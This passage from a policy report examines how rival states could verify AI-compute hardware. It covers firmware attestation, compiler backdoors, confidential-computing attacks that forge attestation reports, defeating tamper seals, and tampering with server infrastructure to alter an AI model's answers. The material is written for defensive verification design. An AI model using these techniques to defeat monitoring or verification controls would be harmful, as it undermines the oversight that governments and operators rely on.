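Malicious firmware can also return a clean copy of the code when an inspector tries to read it from the device. In Rashid's attack on the Ledger Nano S, the security chip received such a copy.

Firmware is easier to check than circuitry in one respect, because it is a file that inspectors can compare exactly with the approved version without destroying the device. So they could check every device instead of a sample. If copying and comparing the firmware took five minutes per tap, one person could check the 12,500 taps in the earlier example in about 1,040 hours. But inspectors first need a true copy of the code that the device runs.

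### Secure boot and attestation step by step

Secure boot controls which code a device may run, and attestation gives an outsider a signed statement of which code it is running. Both use key pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs files with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. Each step depends on something that must already be trustworthy.

| Step | What happens | What has to be trustworthy already |
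|---|---|---|
| Key | The maker creates a pair of keys and fixes the public one permanently in the chip | The maker, and the factory that puts the key in |
| Signature | At start-up, permanent code in the chip (the boot ROM) checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid; that piece then checks the one after it | The boot ROM and the circuits beneath it; everyone who can use the private key |
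| Measurement | Before each piece runs, the piece before it computes its hash and adds this to a record | The first piece of code, which nothing else measures |
| Reference value | Somebody works out what the record should be if the device runs the approved firmware | Whoever does the calculation |
| Signed report | The device signs the record with its own secret key, and the Verifier compares it with the reference value | The secrecy of that key, and whoever vouches that it belongs to a genuine device |

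The record of measurements is a chain of hashes. If Mₙ₋₁ is the record so far and cₙ is the next piece of firmware, the device calculates

Mₙ = H(Mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(cₙ))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing any piece of firmware changes every later value in the chain. Later code can't hide the change, because the hardware lets it add to the record but not rewrite it. With each request, the Verifier also sends a new random number, which the device signs together with the record. Otherwise an altered device could send a report saved from before the alteration.

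A valid signature doesn't show that firmware is up to date, so an attacker might load an old version with a known flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by keeping a version number in secure memory and refusing anything older. In November 2026, however, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin defeated the rollback protection in some Winbond memory chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, the attack requires physical access, and the only fix is to replace the chip.

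For a server processor, the maker usually vouches for the signing key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes this process for virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent on a shared server. An AMD processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine's initial state, and a chain of certificates links the signature to AMD. The customer can then check what is running without trusting the company that operates the server. A Chinese Verifier would get less assurance from the signed measurement, because it would have to trust an American company to identify the genuine keys.

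A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues tested seven ways of tying attestation to a network connection. None stopped an attacker from showing a customer a legitimate server and then diverting the data to another, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. A Prover could similarly keep an unaltered tap in another room to answer the Verifier's requests while an altered one monitored the network. To prevent this, the Verifier would have to record each tap's public key in advance and confirm during visits which tap was on which cable.

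### Thompson's compiler

The measurement step has a more basic weakness, which the programmer Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The lecture was about compilers, the programs that turn source code into binaries. Programmers usually compile each new version of a compiler with the previous one.

Thompson first altered a compiler to add a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix program that checks passwords. The password program's source code stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source could see the change. He therefore added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. From then on, the compiler's clean source code still produced a malicious compiler, which added the backdoor to every password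 program it compiled.

Even a careful reading of the source code would not reveal the backdoor. Thompson warned that such changes become harder to detect at lower levels, such as in microcode, which controls the inner workings of a processor.

Baker and colleagues point out that a device that measures its own firmware has the same problem. If the first piece of code is malicious, it can measure a clean copy of the next piece and run a different one. The device will then sign a report that matches the reference value. Baker and colleagues still expect attestation to detect less sophisticated attacks, since an attacker who can change only the later code can't stop the earlier code from measuring it.

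In verification hardware, a corrupted compiler could put malicious code in the firmware that both sides approve, and a corrupted device could falsely report that it is running that firmware.

### Making sure the approved file is clean

The two sides can check for tampering during compilation by each compiling the same source code on their own computers and comparing the files. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical file. Many builds aren't, because the tools record the time or a folder name, or process files in an order that varies. Programmers can remove these differences, and in tests by Debian, a widely used version of Linux, well over 90% of its packages now build identically. The Huawei evaluation centre struggled with this step for years, but the designers of a tap could make the build reproducible from the start.

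A second build on a separate computer could have exposed the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, an American software company. The attackers, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had put malware on the company's build computers. The malware replaced a source file while an update was compiling, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The signature was valid and the stored source code was clean, but an uninfected computer would have produced a different file from that code.

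A second build doesn't help if both sides use the same corrupted compiler. David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, proposed a test for this in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the two sides want to check compiler A, which somebody made by compiling its source code s with A itself. They also have an unrelated compiler, T, and use it to compile s in two stages:

A₁ = T(s)

A₂ = A₁(s)

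T(s) means the file that T produces from s. A₁ will differ from A, because different compilers translate the same program differently, but it should behave the same way. Given the same source code, A₁ and A should therefore produce the same file, so A₂ should be identical to A. If it isn't, and the builds are reproducible, A doesn't match its source.

T can have faults of its own, but it would defeat the test only if it recognized the source code of A and inserted the same malicious code. The test suits rivals well because each side can choose its own T. For his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and detected a compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted.

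The test shows only that a compiler matches its source, so somebody still has to read the source. Developers can also rely less on old binaries by starting from a program small enough to check by hand. In 2023 the developers of Guix, another version of Linux, built their compilers and other tools from a single 357-byte binary, although the process still ran on an existing operating system.

### Reading the code from outside

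Once the two sides agree on a file, they have to confirm that the device is running it. Many devices store their firmware in a separate memory chip on the circuit board. Inspectors can switch the device off, connect their own reader to that chip and copy its contents. Because the firmware isn't running, it can't substitute a clean copy.

Some memory chips contain a small controller whose firmware could send one version of the chip's contents to the inspectors' reader and another to the device's processor. Other devices encrypt the firmware they store, so inspectors would need the key or an encrypted copy of the approved file. Some code is also stored inside the processor, where a reader may not reach it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking this code by delayering the chip and scanning its memory, ideally only the boot ROM, which holds the first code to run. That destroys the chip, so inspectors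 would again have to rely on samples. But the boot ROM is often part of the circuit pattern, so all chips made from the same design should contain the same code.

Nobody can rewrite a boot ROM, so a sound one gives the device a trustworthy starting point for its measurements, but any flaw in the ROM is also permanent. In 2026 Kaspersky disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of several Qualcomm chips for phones, cars and industrial systems, which in some cases could give an attacker full control, according to The New Indian Express. The Hacker News describes an earlier case in which Google researchers found a faulty signature check in the permanent code that loads updates on AMD processors. Designers can lower this risk by making the boot ROM do very little, perhaps only load, measure and check the next piece of firmware, so that both sides can read every line of its code.

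Even if a device starts with the approved firmware, that firmware may be replaced later. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that goes up whenever the device runs without approved firmware and can never go down. If the Prover ran other firmware between visits and then restored the approved version, the higher count would reveal the change.

The Verifier also needs a reference value it can trust. Makers normally publish these values, but a dishonest maker could publish the value for malicious firmware. If the firmware is open and the build is reproducible, each side can calculate the value itself. This is harder on an AI chip, where the measured code may include the Prover's secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides create the value together by emulating a correct start-up on a system that hides the code from the Verifier. They mention confidential computing as one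 option, but caution that it is secure only on hardware the Verifier has other reasons to trust.

### Attestation failures in 2025 and 2026

Confidential computing encrypts a program's memory so that even the server's operator can't read it, and uses attestation to show the customer what is running. Baker and colleagues expect AI chips to need it for some kinds of on-chip verification. Researchers broke confidential computing several times in 2025 and 2026.

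In April 2026 a team at ETH Zurich showed that an operator who controlled a server's start-up firmware could read protected memory on AMD processors and forge attestation reports (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the November and December 2025 fixes for its main server processors, and the minimum firmware versions that customers should look for in an attestation report.

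In November 2026 researchers from ETH Zurich published Mior, another way to forge reports. The attacker must control the start-up firmware and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD had a fix dated August 12 but did not plan to give server makers the complete firmware until December. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that can extract the secret behind the attestation keys from one generation of AMD processors if the attacker can run old firmware on the chip. Such a processor could prove that it was up to date and still be insecure. The researchers reported the attack to AMD and discussed possible remedies.

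Other attacks require physical access. TEE.fail, from 2025, defeated the protections on Intel, AMD and Nvidia products and could extract Intel's attestation key, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. DDRop works against Intel and AMD processors if the attacker controls the server's software and can briefly open the machine to insert a circuit board that costs less than $200 to build (The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026)).

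Manufacturers do not always fix such flaws. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no fix for one physical attack because the attack is outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is meant to resist. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released protections against another physical attack in December 2025, even though that attack was also outside the threat model.

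Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a product aimed at cloud customers, whose provider has a reputation to protect. But a Prover owns the building and operates the servers, so it could probably meet the preconditions of every attack above. Patches will fix some of these flaws, but researchers at one university published two ways to forge reports within seven months, and others may well remain. For now, an attestation report from a server in the Prover's data center is weak evidence of what that server is running.

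A report about the main processor may also not cover the rest of the server. In October 2026 Eclypsium, an American firmware security company, demonstrated with Nvidia that tampering elsewhere in a server could change an AI model's answers. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, writes that traditional security controls could miss such a compromise. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, notes that compromising any one of many components could be enough. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the attacker generally needs network access to the server's management controller or its data processing unit, and certain security settings have to be off.

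Nvidia told CNN that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. These responses are consistent, because a known attack still works on a server whose owner has left the protections off. In a trusted cluster, the two sides would have to agree on the memory protection settings and on a reference value for every component with firmware.

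### Who may change the firmware

Makers usually fix firmware flaws with updates, which are also a convenient way to deliver malicious code. Normally only the device's maker signs updates, so anyone who controls the maker or steals its key can approve malicious ones. In 2019 Kaspersky revealed that attackers had distributed a malicious version of an update program from ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, signed with the company's genuine certificates. The malicious version targeted about 600 particular computers and stayed inactive on the rest. A malicious signed update for network taps could likewise activate in only one data center.

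Makers don't always protect their keys. In 2024 Binarly, which had earlier found MSI's leaked keys, identified hundreds of computer models whose secure boot depended on a test key labeled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of that key had leaked.

To support the joint control that Petrie and Aarne propose, the device would hold several parties' public keys and count the valid signatures on each update. Suppose two governments hold two keys each and an international agency holds one. If three signatures were enough, the agency and one government could approve an update without the other government. A four-signature threshold would ensure that both governments had signed and would still allow updates if one key were lost, but it would give each government a veto.

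A signature is useful only if the signer has checked the file, so each side should build the update from source before approving it. The two sides also have to protect the approval rules. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change the rules for accepting later ones, so one careless approval could give away control of all future updates.

When someone steals a key, devices have to stop accepting it. Baker and colleagues point out that many cryptographic systems can already revoke keys, but this is harder on a device without a network connection because somebody has to deliver the instruction. A Prover that had stolen the key would have a strong incentive not to deliver it. The Verifier could demand a report showing that each tap had received the instruction, and inspect any tap that hadn't. Revoking a key should block new updates but let the approved firmware keep running. Otherwise,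 either side could use revocation to shut the devices down.

Joint review also slows urgent fixes. The ETH Zurich team reported its first flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD took three to four months to release fixes for its main server processors, even though it did not have to consult a rival government. During a joint review, the Prover's engineers would read about the flaw before the devices received the fix, and could exploit it. If the agreement exempted emergency patches from review, as Britain's rules on Huawei equipment do, a party that wanted to install malicious code could claim an emergency.

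The two sides could agree in advance on what to do during a review. Baker and colleagues' options for flawed hardware include taking it out of use and relying on other methods, such as staff interviews. An agreement could also allow a faster review for patches that only remove a function, since there is less new code to read. Reviewers would still have to confirm that the patch didn't remove one of the checks.

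The conflict would arise less often if the devices ran less code. In recent years, researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux, which has millions of lines of code. Baker and colleagues think a system built only for verification could be much smaller, and perhaps simple enough for formal verification. A power sensor's firmware could be smaller still, so both sides might prove its main properties before installation and then leave it unchanged for years. A trusted cluster would need more frequent patches because it runs AI software on modern chips, but the Verifier's own staff operate it, so they could install each patch and reread the memory chips afterwards.

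## Whether an inspected device stays trustworthy in use

An inspection shows what a device was like on the day it was inspected. A network tap then spends years in the Prover's building, so the Verifier needs a way to detect later changes. The Prover also needs to know that visiting inspectors haven't tampered with the device.

Designers can protect a device in two main ways. A tamper-evident device keeps traces of interference for the next inspector to find. A tamper-responsive device senses the interference as it happens and erases its keys or disables itself.

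### Seals

A security seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a case. It should look different afterwards, but many seals don't. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that its researchers had defeated every seal they examined, in an average of four minutes and a range of three seconds to two hours. In most of the attacks, they opened the seal, closed it again and repaired the damage. More expensive seals took barely longer to defeat, with each extra dollar adding less than one second on average.

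*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) analyzed another 198 seals. By 2010 Johnston's group, which had moved to Argonne National Laboratory, had results for 244 designs. One person could defeat half of them in 43 seconds or less. About a fifth of the designs played some role in nuclear safeguards.

The people who check the seals matter as much as the seals do. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) describes New Jersey's use of seals to protect the software in its voting machines. Appel, a computer scientist, examined the machines as an expert witness in a lawsuit. Though a beginner at defeating seals, he defeated all four that the state used in the 2008 presidential election, and the state then stopped using them. But officials would probably have missed much cruder tampering. In a sample of 50 forms from an earlier election that year, only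 half gave the seal's serial number. When observers watched five polling places close in November, staff at two of them left the seals on the floor.

Appel lists eight conditions for seals to work. The seal must be in place whenever an attacker has access, impossible to bypass, hard to remove and put back, and hard to replace with another. The owner must keep protected records of which seal is on which device, inspect the seals regularly, train inspectors on each type of seal, and act when inspectors find something wrong. If any condition is not met, the seals are likely to fail.

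Two governments could meet the last four conditions more easily than a county election office. They can pay full-time inspectors, and the Verifier can keep its records in its own country. In *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), Appel adds that every party to an election should be able to debate the choice of seals and have its witnesses trained to spot tampering. He knew of no election where anyone had tried this. An agreement between rivals has only two parties to satisfy, and both would expect a say in choosing the seals anyway.

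The conditions on the seal itself are harder to meet, because the Prover has years to practice on identical seals in a state laboratory. The Verifier's best protection is the number of devices a cheater has to open. In the earlier example, hiding a training run on 1,000 AI chips meant altering 125 taps. If inspectors had only a 5% chance of noticing each resealed tap, checking every tap would give them a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.95¹²⁵) of noticing at least one, compared with 5% if only one tap had been altered. Petrie and Aarne similarly judge that attackers can apparently break Cold War seals but would struggle to do so unnoticed across much of a data center. However, a method that left no trace would work as well on 125 taps as on one.

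### Meshes, fingerprints and radio

A conductive mesh is a fine pattern of wires inside the wall of an enclosure. A circuit measures the mesh constantly, and if a drill cuts a wire, the reading changes and the device erases its keys. The circuit has to keep running during transport and power cuts, so it needs a battery. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) note in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* that the battery shortens the device's life and that these enclosures are more sensitive to their surroundings.

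A physical unclonable function, or PUF, derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences between enclosures and works without a battery. Garb and colleagues studied an envelope that wraps around a circuit board and contains two layers of 16 copper tracks, each a tenth of a millimeter wide. Tracks from the two layers cross, and the small electric charge each crossing can store varies slightly from one to the next. The device measures 128 differences between crossings, calculates a key from them and uses that key to unlock its other keys. A hole 0.3 millimeters across destroys two tracks, so the next calculation gives the wrong key and the other keys stay locked.

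Heat also changes the measurements. On a similar cover, warming from 20°C to 60°C shifted some of them by up to nearly 12 times the typical measurement noise. The device therefore needs an error-correcting code to recover its key in a warm room, but a code that corrects too much will also correct the changes caused by drilling. Garb and colleagues designed a code that corrects for heat but not for drilling. In simulation, an attacker who had drilled through the enclosure still faced the equivalent of guessing a 100-bit number.

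A PUF would suit a network tap, because a tap that someone had opened could no longer sign its reports. But Petrie and Aarne note that recreating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device. The key also passes through wires and memory inside the enclosure, where an attacker might read it with a fine probe. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without destroying the PUF first, or adding sensors that react within milliseconds, though the sensors would probably need a battery, which a PUF alone does not.

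Meshes and PUF enclosures have mostly protected small devices. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tried to protect a whole server by sending radio waves between two antennas inside its metal case. Anything that enters the case changes how the waves reflect. The system records a reference pattern when the server is known to be clean, then raises an alarm whenever a new measurement differs from it by more than a set threshold.

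For ten days a robot pushed a needle one millimeter thick into the running server at 117 places. With the threshold set high enough to avoid any false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of them. With a cheaper radio, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. The researchers left out part of the case that the antennas covered poorly. Some places were also consistently harder to monitor than others, so a Prover with an identical server could look for the weak spots. The team tested only metal needles and didn't test the effects of cold, damp and knocks during shipping.

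A more capable attacker might copy the server, work out its radio pattern and transmit a forgery. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, added a panel of 64 small, individually switchable reflectors. An attacker who doesn't know the panel's current setting can't predict the pattern. The panel also helps the system work with a narrower radio band, whereas the original's band was so wide that it could conflict with radio regulations. But the narrower band requires a good panel setting. With a narrow band and one fixed setting, the system missed a thin needle at 77% of the 250 places tested, while the full band missed none.

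### What certification covers

The American and Canadian governments certify cryptographic devices under the FIPS 140 standard, which has four security levels. From level 3 upwards, a device has to detect physical attacks and erase its keys. Level 4 requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages. Staat and colleagues compare a level 3 device that Amazon uses to protect its customers' keys with IBM's level 4 coprocessor. The level 3 device has a metal case with a switch under the removable cover, while IBM's coprocessor has a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature.

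Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4 in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM model. Both companies say little about how their protections work, which makes the protections hard for outsiders to judge.

A certificate means that an accredited laboratory found the device met the standard's requirements. It doesn't show how much an attack would cost or guarantee that the device would resist an intelligence service. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably compromise even the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

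An AI chip would also be harder to enclose than these small coprocessors, because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall without leaving an opening for a probe. One idea is to pass the air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path and to monitor the foam's shape by radio. A tap or power sensor should run much cooler, so it could probably go in a closed case.

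Ordinary commercial chips may soon include some protection against tampering. In late 2026 AMD announced the Versal TR family, reconfigurable chips with a second die full of sensors bonded to the back of the main one. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, the second die monitors for physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with or removes that die. The back needs protection because an attacker could observe the transistors from there in infrared or disturb them with a laser.

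AMD says that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only certain kinds of attack, which it specifies in product documentation that its public page doesn't link to. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, so outsiders can't test the chips before then. The announcement doesn't change AMD's position on physical attacks against its server processors.

These chips could be useful in network taps, since several proposals use reconfigurable chips. An unprotected version of each chip, with the same logic, is already on sale, so engineers could start designing now and swap in the protected version later. But a second die covering the whole back of the chip would probably also block the infrared inspection that Huang developed. If so, the two sides would give up a way to check the chip themselves in return for protection designed by one American company.

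### Cameras, signals and return visits

Cameras could show who approached a device between inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include tamper-proof cameras, seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which the Verifier can demand when it suspects a violation. Data centers usually have cameras already, but the Verifier would need ones whose feed the Prover can't replace with old footage. Scher and Thiergart rate a package of video surveillance, seals and possibly attestation as highly feasible within one to five years.

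Nuclear inspectors have long relied on cameras in sealed housings, but this monitoring depends on the host country's cooperation. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 working cameras belonging to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The removal was itself a warning, but the agency later said that it had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and couldn't reconstruct what it had missed.

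The device can also report on itself between visits, as in attestation, by signing the Verifier's random numbers with a key that it would lose if someone opened the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest a frequent "all OK" signal, with an investigation whenever one doesn't arrive. A valid reply shows only that the key still exists, so these replies can't replace visits. Across an air gap, the Prover's staff would have to carry the messages, so replies would come less often.

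Inspectors can return to check what the signals don't cover, by comparing the cables and seals with their photographs, weighing the device and repeating the firmware check. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) argues that they would need to do more than inspectors did under New START, and expects future measuring systems to be larger and more complex. As with the first sample, the Prover shouldn't know in advance which taps inspectors will check next.

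### Replacing a failed tap

Ordinary breakdowns may weaken these arrangements more than spectacular attacks do. If 2% of the 12,500 taps in the earlier example failed each year, the two sides would have to replace 250 a year, or about one every working day. Each replacement would give someone a legitimate reason to open a rack, break a seal and install new hardware.

| Step | How custody can break | What both sides should record |
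|---|---|---|
| The tap stops reporting | The Prover may have caused the fault | The last signed report; camera footage since then; what the servers behind the tap were doing |
| Inspectors examine it in place | Someone may have moved or opened it before they arrived | Photographs of the seals and cables; serial numbers; weight |
| The two sides pick a spare | Either may have prepared a particular spare | The list of sealed spares; the jointly generated random number; the state of the spare's seals |
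| A technician installs it | It may go on the wrong cable, or someone may add a part | The new tap's public key, cable and seal numbers; the names of everyone present |
| The old tap leaves the rack | Its key may still work, and its memory may hold the Prover's traffic | The time when the Verifier stopped accepting the key; the seals on the transport box |
| Both sides examine and destroy it | Someone may swap it on the way | Everyone who handled it; each side's findings; a witnessed destruction |

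Each side should keep a copy of the record signed by the other, so that a later dispute over a missing seal does not depend on whose files are believed.

Cheating is easiest in the hours between a tap's failure and its replacement, because nothing is monitoring the servers behind it. Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off any hardware that inspectors can't verify and continuing to check that it stays off. If tap failures meant turning off eight AI chips for a day, 250 times a year, a data center with 100,000 chips would lose about 0.005% of its computing time. A failed gateway at the edge of the data center, however, could cut off the whole site, so the two sides would want a second one already installed and inspected.

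Radio sensing needs particular care at installation. Technicians can open the case and record a new reference pattern, unlike with a mesh, and Staat and colleagues count this as an advantage. But if someone adds an implant before the new pattern is recorded, the system will treat the implant as normal. Both teams would have to inspect the open case and stay until the measurement was finished.

Designers can also reduce the number of repairs. In New Jersey, technicians had to take the cover off each voting machine every year or two to change the batteries, and Appel concluded that no seal could protect the machine from those technicians. A tap with a battery-backed mesh would have the same problem unless the two sides replaced the whole unit when the battery ran down. Smaller enclosures would need to be opened less often. If each AI chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure around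 one chip would probably stay shut for years, while an enclosure around a rack of 72 would have a 97.5% chance of a failure within a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside large enclosures so that a few failures wouldn't force anyone to open them.

### False alarms and sabotage

Frequent signals give an attacker less time but raise more false alarms. If each of the 12,500 taps sent a signal every minute, the Verifier would expect 18 million a day. If one in a million were lost by accident, there would be 18 false alarms a day, and inspectors who investigate that many harmless faults may stop looking closely. With a signal every hour, there would be about one false alarm every three days, but the Prover would have up to an hour to work unnoticed.

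A false alarm costs much more when the device responds by destroying something. Petrie and Aarne describe ways to disable an AI chip permanently, including a surge of stored electricity. If false alarms disabled one chip in a thousand this way each year, a data center with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. The Prover could probably afford that, but it would worry more about someone setting off all the alarms at once.

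An attacker might be able to set off the tamper response without any access to the inside of the enclosure. Staat and colleagues observe that jamming the radio sensor triggers the response, and conclude that the attacker gains nothing. That is true if the attacker wants the keys, but not if the attacker wants to shut down the data center. Some devices also treat extreme temperatures as tampering, and the radio sensor has to treat even a brief loss of power the same way, because someone might have tampered during the outage. A broken cooling system or a long blackout could therefore have the same effect as an attack.

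Seals have a milder version of this problem. Appel warns that someone can cast doubt on an election by cutting the seals, without changing any votes. In a data center, either side could damage seals and blame the other, which is another reason to have cameras that both can check.

A safer response for a tap is to erase its keys and leave everything else running. The Verifier loses one source of evidence until someone replaces the tap, and the Prover loses no AI chips. A saboteur could still use the rule about switching off unverified servers to cause a temporary shutdown, so the two sides would need to agree on what to do if many taps failed at once. They might let the servers keep running while inspectors observe them directly.

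### Evidence afterwards or prevention

How much protection an agreement needs depends on whether it only has to reveal violations or also has to prevent them. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Tamper evidence deters a government that wants to cheat in secret. If a forbidden training run takes three months and inspectors find the broken seals within one month, the other side still has time to respond. Scher and Thiergart stress that tamper evidence needs some form of enforcement because it doesn't stop anyone from tampering.

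Evidence after the fact does less for the Prover, because it can't undo a leak. The Prover would still depend mainly on confinement.

Enforcement through the hardware is much more demanding. Some proposals would lock AI chips so that they won't run forbidden work. Baker and colleagues see a large advantage in this, since the lock would work even in a data center that the Verifier didn't know about. But no inspector would check the seals there, so the enclosure itself would have to detect an attack and disable the chip before the attacker could remove the lock. A PUF alone may not be enough. It could keep the chip's firmware encrypted, but Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker would need only one decrypted copy to run every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

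The same protection would be needed if a government stopped hiding its violations, expelled the inspectors and kept the chips. The important figure would then be the cost of unlocking each chip. For 10,000 chips that cost $300 million to buy, a state would pay $10 million at $1,000 per chip, or $1 billion at $100,000 per chip. No published test shows which figure is closer to the real cost for a determined state.

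## Whether rival states would disclose enough to trust each other's devices

Every method of checking a device requires access. Inspectors need a chip's layout to compare the chip with it, and they need permission to enter a building to check the seals inside. Rival states have given each other this kind of access before, mostly in nuclear arms control. They revealed a good deal about where their weapons were and how many they had, but very little about how the weapons worked.

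### Authentication and certification

In nuclear arms control, inspectors authenticate a measuring instrument to make sure it correctly reports what it measures, and the host certifies it to make sure it is safe to use and won't leak secrets. In an agreement on AI, the Verifier would authenticate a network tap and the Prover would certify it.

Each side wants to be the last to handle the instrument, so that the other can't alter it afterwards, but only one can be. Joint random selection, in which inspectors choose one copy to use and others to dismantle, largely solves this problem.

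A second conflict remains, over how much the instrument reveals. Inspectors would most like to see a warhead's raw gamma-ray spectrum, because a convincing one is hard to fake. But the spectrum contains design details, so the host will show only the red or green light of an information barrier, which is very easy to fake.

Inspectors can make up for some of this by testing the instrument on known objects. Before and after the real measurement, both sides can place an agreed plutonium sample in front of the detector, then an empty container, and check that the lights are correct. This would expose a broken or crudely altered instrument, but not one with a hidden trigger that falsifies only the real measurement. A network tap raises the same difficulty, because the Verifier could most easily authenticate a tap that sent it all the traffic, while the Prover could most easily certify one that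 sent only a single pass or fail result.

### American instruments in Russian plants

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on equipment for measuring radiation in the late 1980s. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a long-range missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors could confirm that a closed canister held an SS-25 by measuring the neutrons around it, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

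The Americans installed an X-ray machine at the gates of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk to image part of each large canister that left. In March 1990 Soviet officials, who disputed how the Americans would operate the machine, drove several missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors scan them. The two governments later settled the procedures, and inspections under the INF Treaty continued until 2001.

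The longest-running equipment was installed as part of a commercial deal. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. American laboratories built monitors that measured the uranium's flow and enrichment through the pipe walls. They ran unattended in Russian nuclear plants, in cities closed to most foreigners, from 1999 until the program ended in 2013. So a state can accept a rival's hardware in its sensitive sites. But the uranium was a gas by the time it reached the pipes, so the monitors could reveal nothing about the shape of a warhead, and Russia earned well over $10 billion from the sales.

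The two countries made less progress with weapon parts. In August 2000 American specialists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a system that measured a plutonium weapon component behind an information barrier. It checked six properties, including the plutonium's mass and age, and showed the results as colored lights. Russia's AVNG, a similar device, came out of a project with the International Atomic Energy Agency that ended in 2002 with a model agreement that nobody signed. The United States helped pay for a large plutonium store at Mayak in Russia, which opened in 2003, but the two governments never agreed on measurements to confirm that the plutonium came from weapons.

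Later inspections under New START avoided the problem because inspectors used neutron detectors only to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear really were. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Most cooperation between American and Russian nuclear laboratories had already ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

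*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds reasons for optimism in the wider nuclear record. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States also allowed inspectors and their equipment near sensitive information. The strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities. Baker concludes that verification based on AI chips would face difficulties that states have managed before, if researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect the hardware without exposing secrets.

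Much of the argument depends on that condition. A location or a count is a much less sensitive secret than a design, and the nuclear powers never used a device under a treaty that could check a warhead while hiding its design. Baker also expects states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they treat AI risks as a lower priority.

### Trade secrets in AI chips

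Chips add a difficulty that warheads don't have, because companies own most of the secrets. No single company or government could hand over everything an inspector would need to check a leading AI chip. Nvidia owns the circuit design of its chips but licenses some of the blocks and cells in it from other firms, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC owns the manufacturing process. Governments guard these secrets too. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people under the island's national security law over the theft of details of TSMC's newest process.

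American policy is also moving towards tighter control, and a government that won't sell a chip to its rival is unlikely to share the chip's layout. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, aims to stop companies from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

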